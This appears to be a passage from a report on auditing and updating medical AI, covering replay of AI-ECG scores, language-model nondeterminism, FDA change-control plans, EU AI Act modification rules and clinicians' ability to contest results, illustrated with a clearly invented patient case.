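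Rounding alone may not explain the invented patient's gap of 0.0004. Many models calculate with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, so rounding usually changes their scores by much less than 0.0004. A gap this large is more typical of a shorter number format, which some graphics processors use to save time, or of a small change in the signal processing. The gap doesn't alter her finding, but the auditor should look for the cause, because the same gap would matter to a patient with a score of 0.4998.

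Resampling is a likely cause when a replay gives a different score. Software that converts 250 samples a second into 500 has to estimate a new value between each pair of old ones. If four neighbouring samples are 0.0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4 millivolts, a straight line between the middle two gives a new value of 0.60, while a common curve-fitting formula that uses all four gives 0.65. The difference is half a small square on ECG paper, and it occurs at the steep part of the heartbeat. A replay with the right model but the wrong resampling code may therefore give the wrong score. It may also do so if the archive holds a filtered copy of the signal and the model originally used the unfiltered one.

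Sometimes a replay gives no score. In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, a study of two AI-ECG models, quality checks left 57 of 1,820 ECGs without a result, and 60% of those had voltages outside the accepted range. If the software originally accepted an ECG but rejects it in a replay, the auditor should check whether the amplitude scale is missing or has changed.

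### New recordings and printouts

A second ECG from the same patient is a new input, so it can't replace the stored one in a replay. The best evidence on how much the result may change comes from *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* by Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026). They tested a commercial ECG machine that estimates, on a four-level scale, the risk that a person in normal rhythm also has episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

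When the researchers reanalysed 60 stored ECGs, every one got the same level as before. Then they compared two ECGs that 149 patients had had within four minutes of each other:

| Change in risk level | Two ECGs within 4 minutes (149 patients) | Two ECGs about 15 minutes apart (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 17 |
| One level | 69 | 9 |
| Two levels | 7 | 3 |
| Three levels | 0 | 1 |

The variation therefore came from the input rather than the software. About half the patients changed level within four minutes, and one healthy volunteer went from low to high in about 15 minutes. She was 28, below the product's minimum age of 40, but excluding people who didn't meet the manufacturer's criteria hardly changed the overall pattern. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood*, a later study with the same system, took each patient's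 level from a single ECG, so it lists this variability as a limitation.

Hamada and colleagues also conclude that moving the chest electrodes up or down one rib space affects the result. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They measured agreement with the first recording on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.47 with the electrodes too high and 0.33 with them too low. But it was also only 0.47 when they repeated the recording with every electrode in its proper place, and 0.69 when they moved all the limb electrodes to the torso. Thirty participants are too few to reliably separate the effect of electrode position from ordinary variation.

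These figures may not apply to an AI-ECG for low ejection fraction. A four-level result has three boundaries that a patient can cross, while a positive or negative finding has one, so fewer patients might change category. The study also used one manufacturer's machines and doesn't show how much results vary between makes. Still, the invented patient scored only 0.03 below the threshold, and a second ECG at 09:18 might well have come out positive. A replay can't show whether it would have, because nobody recorded a second ECG.

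*Automated Echocardiographic Detection of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* reports the same pattern for a model that looks for heart failure with a normal ejection fraction in heart ultrasound videos. The same video clip always gave the same output. The researchers had two different clips for 82 patients, and the outputs matched for 64. The result switched between positive and negative for six patients, and moved into or out of "no classification" for the other 12. An auditor who runs a different clip from the right examination could therefore get the opposite answer even though the model is working normally.

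An audit should rely on the stored waveform, even when a printout is easier to find. The invented patient's stored waveform scores 0.4702 on version 2.3. If someone scanned her printed ECG, converted the lines back into numbers and ran the same version on them, the score would be 0.52, which is positive. Her lawyer might present this as proof that the software missed her weak heart, but those numbers were not the model's original input.

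A typical printout omits much of the recording. *A comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches* explains that it shows 2.5 seconds of each lead, one block after another, with one to three leads printed for the full 10 seconds. With one full-length lead, the page shows less than a third of the original signal. Models trained on 10 seconds of all leads at once did worse on digitised printouts. A model trained on 2.5-second segments did about as well on them as on digital recordings, so the layout seems to reduce performance more than the scanning does.

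Converting a paper ECG back to a digital signal can be quite accurate. *A fully-automated paper ECG digitisation algorithm using deep learning* describes a tool whose output had a 96% correlation with the original signal for 45 ECGs that the team had printed, scanned and converted back. But correlation measures only whether two lines rise and fall together, so a trace with the right shape at half the correct height would still have a 100% correlation, and an AI-ECG may depend on the height. If only a printout survives, the auditor can use the AI-ECG's score for the converted trace as rough evidence, clearly labelled, but should not call it a replay.

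### Why a language model may answer differently

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates how likely every possible token is, and the software usually picks one at random according to those likelihoods. With the logged temperature and random seed, the software can repeat its random choices. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

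In practice, the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

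The main cause is batching. A server handles requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the processor divides its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also explains. This changes the rounding slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in which a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it. An AI-ECG can have the same rounding error, but it produces only one number. A language model uses each token as input for the next, so a single changed token can alter everything after it.

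In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running 350 requests one at a time, repeating them on a busy server and comparing the texts. Typically, the two texts matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, and almost no tokens matched immediately after that.

Many of these differences are harmless. Queens is in New York City, so the two versions of Feynman's birthplace fail a test for identical text but agree in substance. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary batching gave the same text in only 53% of comparisons. In a separate check of 188 requests where the model had to choose an action for other software to carry out, the action changed in two. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that wording changes far more often than actions do. The rare changes of action are the ones to worry about in a clinic, where "consider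 an echocardiogram" and "order an echocardiogram" could easily be almost equally likely outputs.

Retrieved documents may also have changed since the original answer, so the replay should supply the stored ones directly and skip the search.

Hosted models, which run on the supplier's servers, are the hardest to replay. The supplier may change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the product name, or may withdraw the model. The hospital then can't rerun the earlier version, even if it logged exactly which one it used. For advice that might lead to a claim years later, this is a good reason to prefer a model that the hospital can store, or a supplier that agrees in writing to keep old versions running.

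### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab solved the batching problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on a graphics processor. The new "batch-invariant" kernels add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests the server is handling. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The new kernels were slower than the standard software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the kernels and reduced the extra time to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

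Later measurements on busy servers were less encouraging. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in one batch at 931 tokens a second. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels could cut a server's output by up to 74%.

Three teams have since proposed cheaper methods:

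- Gond and colleagues let the server write quickly, then recalculate short stretches of the answer in a fixed way and redo any that differ. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through the check, and the researchers name auditing as one such use. More than half of those requests needed no corrections.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill the batch with dummy entries, so that it always has the same size. Their system's output was between 15% and 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.
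- Qi and colleagues keep prompts together but give each one a slot of fixed size. This added between 0.5% and 0.8% to the response time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Their timings leave out the time that requests spend waiting in a queue.

Each team measured its own system, with different models and machines, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. They do make it hard for a supplier to claim that repeatable answers are impossible or impractical. A hospital whose adviser handles a few hundred questions a day could also process each request alone, since the slowdown would matter little at that volume. This would still need testing, because Qi and colleagues found that one attention library, which handles a central step of the model's calculation, gave different texts for the same prompt even when it was processed alone. The variation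 stopped when they switched the library off.

The hospital has to turn these methods on before the adviser gives any answer that may later need to be reproduced. If an adviser answered a question in March on an ordinary server, its answer depended partly on which other requests were in the same batch, and nobody records those. Replaying the question in October with batch-invariant kernels will give the same text every time, but that text may differ from the log. The auditor can then only run the question many times under ordinary conditions and report how often the logged recommendation appears. The log entry is believable if the recommendation appears in 97 of 100 runs, but if it never appears, the prompt, the documents or the model has probably changed.

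### The sepsis pilot in San Diego

One of the four MedLog pilots in *A global log for medical AI* measured how consistently a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions about real patients. UC San Diego Health uses the model to assess from patients' notes whether their treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, met a national quality standard. It doesn't use the model to advise on treatment.

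Over three months the log recorded 3,766 model calls for 48 patients, covering 17 questions. Mean agreement between repeated runs was 95.4%, and for 83.6% of the patient-question pairs all the answers agreed. Questions with a documented answer did best:

| Question | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
| Where did the patient go after discharge? | 98.9% |
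| Does this note show that the patient had already left hospital? | 90.0% |
| Does the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Is there an infection? | 86.4% |

The bottom three questions require interpretation. For example, a patient who "went down to radiology" has left the ward but not the hospital, and the model has to infer this from the note. On that question, its answers contradicted each other at least once for 36.6% of the patients.

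In the "repeated runs", the software sent the model the same question seven times in a row for each section of a patient's notes and took the majority answer, so the 3,766 calls amount to 538 sets of seven. The agreement figure is the share of matching pairs within a set. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so if six are "yes" and one is "no", 15 pairs match, or 71%. The majority answer is still "yes", so the final answers were probably steadier than the percentages suggest. But these runs were not replays in the audit sense, and the pilot didn't test whether the system would give the same answers a month later, after a change of server or software.

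Agreement also doesn't show that the answers were right. All seven came from the same model reading the same notes, so a misleading sentence or a missing page could cause the same error in all of them. A program that answered "no infection" for everybody would score 100% on agreement. To measure accuracy, someone has to compare the answers with an independent standard, such as a careful review by trained staff.

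The same limit applies to AI-ECG. In the obstetric study, one of the two models detected only 46% of the women with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. If that model is locked, it will miss the same ECGs in every replay. For the invented patient, 0.4702 is good evidence that version 2.3 produced the logged score from her recording, but not that her heart was healthy on 3 March.

### Stored answers and new calls

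"Reproduce" can mean two things. The first is recalculating a result from stored answers. Anyone with access to San Diego's log could count the matching pairs among the 3,766 stored answers and get 95.4% again. This checks the arithmetic, requires no model and should give the same figure in ten years. The second is sending the stored prompts to the model again, which tests whether the model still behaves as it did.

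A report that calls its results reproducible should specify whether it means that others can check the archived output or that they can get the same result by running the system again. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, illustrate their treatment adviser with a single archived run, in which it ranked cautious local radiotherapy first. An outsider could use the archive to check that the paper describes this output correctly, but would have to run the adviser again to see whether it ranks the treatments in the same order. The researchers also prepared their 100 cases as fixed snapshots of the input. Without a similar record, a new run would not test whether the adviser gives the same answer to the same input.

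A hospital needs both exercises, and should label the results so that nobody confuses them. New output must never overwrite the stored answer, which is the only evidence of what the clinician could have read. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor has only the stored answer to work from. The auditor can still check whether the advice matched the guideline in force at the time and whether the clinician followed the advice, but not whether the model would have given the same advice to the next patient.

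## Updating the model while past outputs stay checkable

On 20 April 2026, nearly seven weeks after the invented patient's ECG, the hospital replaced version 2.3 of its AI-ECG with version 2.4. The new version scores her March recording 0.56, above the threshold of 0.50. The auditor could also get 0.4702 from version 2.3, but only because someone had kept a copy that still ran.

### Everything that can change a recommendation

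The model is only one of several parts that can change what a clinician is told.

| Part | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Retraining on more ECGs | Manufacturer |
| Threshold | Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 | Manufacturer or hospital |
| Preprocessing | A new filter for muscle noise | Manufacturer, or the maker of the ECG machine |
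| Input mapping, which connects hospital data to the model's inputs | A new code for sex in the patient record | Hospital or health-record vendor |
| Retrieval sources | A new edition of a heart failure guideline | Supplier of a language-model adviser, or the hospital |
| Prompt | A hidden instruction to keep answers short | Supplier or hospital |
| Interface | Showing "low risk" in place of "not detected" | Health-record vendor |

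With a threshold of 0.45, version 2.3 would have classified the invented patient as positive, using the same weights and giving her the same score. A change to the interface doesn't alter the finding, but displaying it as "low risk" may reassure a clinician more than "not detected" would.

Updates often leave the model's weights unchanged. Anumana submitted version 2.4.0 mainly so that the software could accept recordings from two more Philips ECG machines. The evidence that the FDA summarises consists of software and labelling checks, with no new clinical study.

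A version number for the model alone therefore covers only one row of the table. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) distinguishes between the model (a mathematical construct), the software function that uses it and the whole device. Even the device's version number may not cover a mapping that the hospital wrote itself or a display made by another company.

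A hospital can solve this with a manifest, a short file that lists the version and hash of every part in the table. Each decision record stores the manifest's identifier. When any part changes, the hospital issues a new manifest, even if the model stays at version 2.3. If positive results double one week, an auditor can look up which parts changed.

### Changes the FDA agrees to in advance

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Updates specified in a predetermined change control plan, like the one the FDA cleared with Anumana's algorithm, do not need a new submission because the agency has already authorised them.

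FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI devices. It dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and follows a version the FDA issued in December 2024. The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in statute, and a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can be selling an illegal device.

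As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, a plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It states whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same change.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the pass marks.
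3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, including the risk of bias.

The 2024 text gives a hypothetical example from intensive care. A manufacturer may retrain a monitoring model to cut false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise that without a new submission, because the plan didn't include it.

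A margin of this kind allows a small loss of sensitivity at each update. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, sensitivity can fall from 85% to 82% over three updates that all pass. To guard against this, the FDA asks manufacturers in its 2024 text to compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

Several elements of a plan help an auditor directly:

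- **Identifiers.** A new version or model needs a new unique device identifier, the code that US rules require on most device labels.
- **Notice to users.** The labelling should tell users that the device has a plan and, after an update, what changed and on what evidence. Release notes or a version history can carry this.
- **Monitoring.** The protocol should describe how the manufacturer will watch performance in real use, how often, and what would trigger action.
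- **Rollback.** It should also give criteria for returning to an earlier version.

An appendix to the 2024 text goes further, but only as questions for manufacturers to consider: how users will see the version when they review an output, whether they can decline an update, and how the company will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. A hospital should ask the vendor the same questions before buying, and separately request a runnable copy of each old version. The FDA's record-keeping rules cover documents such as design changes and approvals, so they don't guarantee that a working model is kept.

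The January 2025 draft on lifecycle management covers change plans and other topics, including risk assessment, data management and performance monitoring. It was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's device centre still planned to finalise it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the B-list, for documents the centre will publish if resources permit. A contract that refers to this guidance should therefore name the January 2025 draft and specify what happens if the final text differs.

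### What the public can learn about a plan

Anumana's plan is the closest real match to the invented case. According to the FDA's summary, the company must validate each update in a retrospective study at several centres, with at least 20% new data. Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least as high as in the old version. One of them must also improve, either in the estimate or in the lower end of its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. Users learn of applicable updates through revised labelling, release notes or other channels.

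Read literally, the summary's rule about the confidence interval would let a model count as improved just because its validation study was bigger. Suppose Anumana kept all the data from its validation study of version 2.3.0 and added 20%, so that the number of affected patients rose from 1,096 to 1,315. A model with the same sensitivity, 84.5%, would then have a lower bound about 0.2 percentage points higher. The full plan may well be stricter.

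The summary mentions no comparison of individual patients' results. Two versions could pass while disagreeing about many people.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes a plan for changing software that estimates ejection fraction from echocardiograms. The plan allows four kinds of change: training on more data, using additional views of the heart, implementing the algorithms more efficiently, and running faster. One pass mark is a typical error (root mean square deviation) of less than 9.2 percentage points against experts' measurements. The error in the original validation study was 7.2 percentage points.

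With errors of that size, an old version could measure a patient at 43% and a new one at 38%, and both could pass. A clinician who uses a 40% cutoff would manage the patient differently depending on which version produced the result.

The Caption plan also limits how often the company may reuse a test set. This is sensible because a developer who keeps testing on the same patients will tend to select versions that happen to work well on those patients. The company shows the version number in the software, keeps a version history in the manual, notifies every customer of an update and follows up until the customer installs it. It intends to have a single version in use across the US, which is good for safety but means that each hospital has to secure a copy of the old version before it upgrades.

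It is easy to check whether a product has a plan, because the FDA's public database has a field for it. The database lists no plan for Tempus ECG-Low EF but does list one for Clarius Ejection Fraction AI, which the FDA cleared on 2 March 2026.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified (Article 43). A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

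Article 43 also exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. The exemption is written only for systems that continue to learn after sale, so a locked AI-ECG that the manufacturer retrains once a year does not fit its wording. The general definition probably leads to the same result, because a retraining that the provider planned in the original assessment is not an unforeseen change. A manufacturer should still get its notified body to confirm this in writing. An FDA authorisation does not bind the notified body, and device law has its own rules on which changes need approval.

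A hospital that itself makes a substantial modification to a system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. Lowering the threshold on its own initiative could count as such a modification, unless the manufacturer's instructions allow it. Older systems stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and the Act's recitals treat "significant" here as equivalent in substance to "substantial". But a product never assessed under the Act has no list of foreseen changes, so it is unclear how much its manufacturer can change before the exemption ends.

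Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after they place the system on the market (Article 18). As in the US, this requirement covers only documents. It does not give the hospital or the patient a right to a working copy of the system.

### The same accuracy, different patients

Suppose a hospital tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 10,000 ECGs. Echocardiograms show a low ejection fraction in 400 of the patients. Each version identifies 340 of them, a sensitivity of 85%.

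| | New version finds | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds** | 315 | 25 | 340 |
| **Old version misses** | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| **Total** | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The summary figure has not moved, but 50 of the 400 patients (12.5%) get a different result. The usual statistical test for paired results, McNemar's, would not raise an alarm either. It squares the difference between the two groups that changed and divides by their sum:

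(25 − 25)² / (25 + 25) = 0

Neither version is more sensitive, as the test showed, but the concern is how many individual results changed. A report on an update should therefore give both the net change, here 0, and the total number of changed results, here 50. The 9,600 patients without the condition need a separate table, since a changed result for one of them either creates a false alarm or removes one.

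In a hospital that records 100,000 ECGs a year with the same mix of patients, the new version would miss 250 people a year whom the old one would have found, and find 250 whom the old one would have missed.

A manufacturer could reasonably call this a fair exchange because the number of missed patients is the same, and for someone who has never had the test, it is. It is less fair if the changes fall unevenly. If most of the newly found patients were men and most of the newly missed were women, the update would have made the product worse for women even though the overall figure stayed at 85%. Clinicians also learn from experience when to distrust a tool, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

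Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this last effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They found that a person and a model can make worse decisions together after the model becomes more accurate, if it makes errors where the person has learned to trust it. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called such errors "negative flips" and reduced them in image classifiers by training the new model to imitate the old one most closely on the cases the old one got right. Using a group of models as the reference reduced the flips further.

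Neither team tested ECG models. The methods can also reduce overall accuracy somewhat, because requiring a new model to agree with its predecessor limits how much it can improve. For an AI-ECG, it seems reasonable to accept a few new misses at an ejection fraction of 39% but to try hard to prevent any at 20%.

### A release procedure

1. Archive the old version in a form that runs. The archive needs everything that a replay does. Anumana supplies its algorithm as a Docker container, a package that bundles a program with its libraries, which makes this easier. A container can still depend on a licence server or a type of processor, so replay 50 stored ECGs from the archive before removing the live copy.

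2. Test both versions on a fixed set of ECGs with known ejection fractions. Include recordings from every ECG machine in use, and some noisy ones. The hospital should not give this set to the manufacturer, who might tune the model to it. Add a fresh set each time as well, because patients and machines change and the fixed set gets old.

3. Run the new version silently on live ECGs for a few weeks, while clinicians still see the old version's results. This can expose faults that a prepared test set hides, such as a mapping that sends the patient's age in months. Label the silent results in the log, or an auditor may think a clinician saw them.

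4. Examine the changed results patient by patient. In the example, a cardiologist would go through all 50. A score that slipped from 0.51 to 0.49 is much less worrying than one that fell from 0.83 to 0.10. The reviewer should also check how low the ejection fractions were and whether the newly missed patients have something in common.

5. Approve or reject the update. A named person does this in writing, against criteria the hospital set before it saw the results. The manufacturer's own tests show average performance across many sites, which may differ from performance at this one.

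6. Announce it. Clinicians need to know the date, the kinds of patients who may get a different result, and that earlier findings came from the earlier version.

7. Keep a way back. The old version should stay ready to restart for some months, with triggers agreed in advance, such as a sudden jump in the share of positive results. Log any return to it as a new change. Otherwise a later auditor will assume that the new version ran throughout.

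During the silent run, the new version will sooner or later flag a patient whom the live version has just classified as negative. If nobody looks at these disagreements until the trial ends, the hospital is keeping a list of patients it may have missed. A cardiologist should review them within days, even though most will turn out to be false alarms.

All this assumes that the hospital controls the update. Where the manufacturer installs updates remotely, the contract should require notice, say 30 days, and access to both versions during that time. It should also give the hospital the right to keep each old version for ten years, the same period as its logs, and to run it for audits only, under a licence that does not expire. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the software, a third party can hold a copy and release it if there is a dispute or the manufacturer goes out of business.

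### Models that keep learning

Some models adjust their parameters as new data arrive, so a version number may not identify the parameters that produced a particular output. The FDA's 2024 text allows plans with automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. It also allows updates to differ between hospitals, so two hospitals could both be running "version 2.3" and get different scores for the same ECG.

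Hospitals can keep past outputs checkable by saving the model's parameters at every change and putting their hash in the decision record. For a model with 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each, one copy takes 40 MB. Daily copies add up to about 15 GB a year, which is trivial. If the model changes after each of 100,000 ECGs, the copies take 4 TB, which is still affordable, but nobody can test 100,000 versions before patients depend on them. Hospitals should therefore prefer a model that collects new data continuously but changes only on fixed dates, after the procedure above.

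Storing the training data and retraining later is a poor substitute for saving each version of the model. The result of training depends on the order of the data and on rounding, so the auditor may end up with a slightly different model.

### When nobody can supply the old version

If a supplier has withdrawn the version of a hosted model that gave the advice, the hospital still has the stored prompt, documents and answer. Three other kinds of evidence are worth planning for:

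- The supplier's version identifier and release notes show whether the supplier admits to a change around that date.
- Logged answers to similar questions from the same weeks show whether the advice was typical.
- A fixed set of test questions, which the hospital sends every night and whose answers it stores, shows how the model was behaving at the time.

The nightly questions cost little and can reveal changes that the supplier never announced. If the adviser recommends an echocardiogram in 48 of 50 test cases every night until 11 June and in 31 of 50 from then on, something changed on that date. Because the answers vary a little anyway, the hospital needs a few weeks of results to learn the normal range.

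None of this lets an auditor run the old model on new inputs. If a clinician wants to know whether the advice would have been different with the correct potassium value, someone would have to run the old version with that value.

### What the score of 0.56 shows

The score is not evidence that version 2.3 was defective, even though version 2.4 classifies the invented patient's March ECG as positive and she did turn out to have a weak heart.

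If the 10,000 ECGs above compare these two versions, version 2.3 missed 60 affected patients and version 2.4 finds 25 of them. A positive result from version 2.4 is therefore not unusual if her heart was already weak in March. Another 25 patients changed from positive to negative. Her changed result alone does not prove a defect in version 2.3, because by the same reasoning theirs would prove a defect in version 2.4.

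The score of 0.56 also does not establish that her ejection fraction was low on 3 March. Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm* reports that only 30.5% of positive results were correct in the validation study of Anumana's 2.3.0. The two scores are not on a common scale, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.56 does not mean that her risk was higher than anyone thought. The clinician could not have used version 2.4 in March, because the hospital didn't have it.

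Future versions would be even weaker evidence. The manufacturer may add her ECG, with the diagnosis from May, to its training data. A later version could then score her recording 0.90 because it was trained on her case. The hospital installed version 2.4 before her admission, so training on her case can't explain the 0.56.

Similarly, under both the 1985 product liability directive, which governs her claim, and its replacement, a product is not defective solely because a better one came out later.

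To show a defect, the auditor would need other evidence, for example that version 2.3 performed below its published sensitivity or missed far more women of her age than men. The release notes for 2.4 might also describe the repair of a fault that affected her recording. The auditor should ask the manufacturer why it released the update and request the full comparison of the two versions.

The 0.56 raises a fair question about 20 April, when the hospital had her ECG and a new version that would have flagged it, 29 days before she was admitted. In its 2024 text, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun available patient data after an update and pass on clinically meaningful differences. It doesn't require them to do so, and there are reasons for caution. If the new version also newly flagged 2% of the 9,600 unaffected patients in the example, rerunning all the old ECGs would produce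 217 new positives, of which 25 would be real. The hospital would then scan nearly nine people for each affected patient it found.

That may be too many for a busy echocardiography department. A narrower rule would cover recent patients who had symptoms, a negative result and no scan since. The invented patient met all three conditions on 20 April.

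## Giving clinicians a way to challenge the system

On the morning of 3 March, a nurse looking after the invented patient typed "disagree, symptoms" into the comment box of the ECG viewer. The viewer stored the comment but did not send it to the decision record, so the record's feedback field shows "none". The hospital could truthfully have said that its staff were free to object, but it had not assigned anyone to read these comments.

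### What contestability demands

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients can use a right to contest a diagnosis effectively only if they can get information about four aspects of it. The last column applies these four aspects to the invented case.

| Aspect | What the patient should be able to find out | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
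| Data | Which personal data the system used, and where they came from | An ECG from the archive; her age and sex |
| Bias | The training data, who labelled them, and any tests for bias | Whether the manufacturer tested version 2.3 on women in their fifties |
| Performance | Accuracy and how it was tested, the main indicators, the alternatives, and what would reopen the diagnosis | How many affected patients version 2.3 misses; that a raised blood test should reopen the question |
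| Division of labour | What the AI did, what staff did, and who is responsible | The software reported "negative"; the clinician put off the scan |

The full list has 13 items, and the list in a later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), has 14. Hospitals must always tell patients that an AI system gave advice. They need not give everyone the rest of the information, but they must be able to supply it if someone contests the advice.

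One objection is that this holds software to a higher standard than doctors, whose reasoning is also partly hidden. Ploug and Holm reply that doctors should face requirements too, adapted to how they are trained. Another objection is that explainable models may be less accurate. Ploug and Holm answer that nobody has to follow the model's calculations step by step, so a hospital can keep its most accurate model. That answer works for most of the list, but is harder to apply to the key input data behind the decision. A network that uses a whole ECG waveform has no short set of key inputs, and the methods for producing one are not always reliable.

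The larger problem for a hospital is that the list provides information but no procedure for objecting. The nurse could have known all 13 answers and still had nobody to send the objection to.

Other accounts start with the procedure. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public submissions on a discussion paper about AI ethics. Most submitters wanted the same process for contesting an AI decision as for a human one, and they emphasised review by a person. They also raised enforceability and redress. Such a process would have helped the nurse, but it assumes that the reviewer can ask the decision-maker for reasons, and a reviewer who sees only "negative" has little to assess.

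In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that a system should explain itself, consider the objector's reasons, and revise its decision-making if the objection succeeds. People can object to an output, to the reasoning behind it or to the whole model. The nurse objected to an output, which people can do without an explanation from the system. A cardiologist who thinks the model fails women under 60 is objecting to the whole model, and needs to know how it behaves across many patients.

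*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tests this approach on a system that weighs arguments for and against treatments. The researchers slightly changed the weights of the arguments about one radiotherapy option and clarified two descriptions about surgery. These changes corrected the recommendations for one patient and improved the system's overall performance. However, this is a single demonstration, and the researchers deliberately chose a version of the system with moderate performance, which left room to improve.

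An AI-ECG contains no such arguments for a clinician to reweigh. If the model is locked, correcting its reasoning for one patient means testing and releasing a new version for everyone. A clinician's objection should therefore lead to an investigation and never change the model directly.

### Which grounds are strong enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should reverse a decision. In their notation, the system returns a positive result if

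p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the recorded data, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and τ is the threshold. The recorded data may differ from the true data, and the model's estimate may differ from the true probability. Even a correct probability can point the wrong way for an individual, so a negative result can be justified by the evidence and still be wrong about the patient. The invented AI-ECG's score need not be a probability, but it can fail in the same three places.

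They identify three grounds for reversing a decision:

- **Incorrect inputs.** The software analysed another patient's ECG, or used the wrong age.
- **Neglected evidence that overrules the result.** The invented patient was breathless and had a raised blood test, neither of which the model could use.
- **Conflicting models.** Two equally well-supported models disagree about the patient. If versions 2.3 and 2.4 are equally accurate, her result depended on which one the hospital happened to be running. That is a reason to look at her again.

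Common explanation methods give weaker grounds for a challenge, because they show at most that the model errs somewhere near this patient's data. Freiesleben and colleagues also criticise an earlier system based on norms, which needs a complete logical specification of the rules and a ranking of every argument's strength. Few hospitals could produce both for cardiology.

Their examples are loans, hiring and exam cheating, where a decision stands until someone reverses it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also focuses on reversal, defining contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. It adds that contesting is harder when a human has the final say, because the patient must also understand how that person used the model's recommendation. A clinician who doubts an AI-ECG result can order the scan without anyone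 revoking the result.

A hospital can ask for much less evidence to reassess one patient than to change the system, since an echocardiogram carries almost no risk. A clinician's note of "Disagree, symptoms" should be enough. Changing the threshold or withdrawing the software affects everyone, so it needs stronger evidence, usually from many cases.

### What a clinician needs in order to object

The result should show which recording the software analysed, when it was made, and the age and sex used. It should also show what the software did not consider. If it had included the line "symptoms and blood tests not used", the clinician would have known that the negative result did not take the breathlessness into account.

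Staff can't be expected to remember the intended population for every product, such as that one excludes patients with paced rhythms and another has a minimum age. The software should check what it can and display a warning if the patient falls outside that population.

The most useful error rate for a clinician deciding whether to challenge a result is how often the software misses people who have the condition. "Misses about 15 in 100 patients with a low ejection fraction" is a better prompt to question a negative result than "98% of negative results are correct", although both figures come from the same Anumana study.

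A clinician with two minutes per patient will rarely check anything, so a hospital that relies on its staff to catch errors has to schedule time for that work.

The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the FDA's guidance on decision support backs its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism is fair, but medical experiments provide better support for the concern.

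### Whether clinicians resist wrong advice

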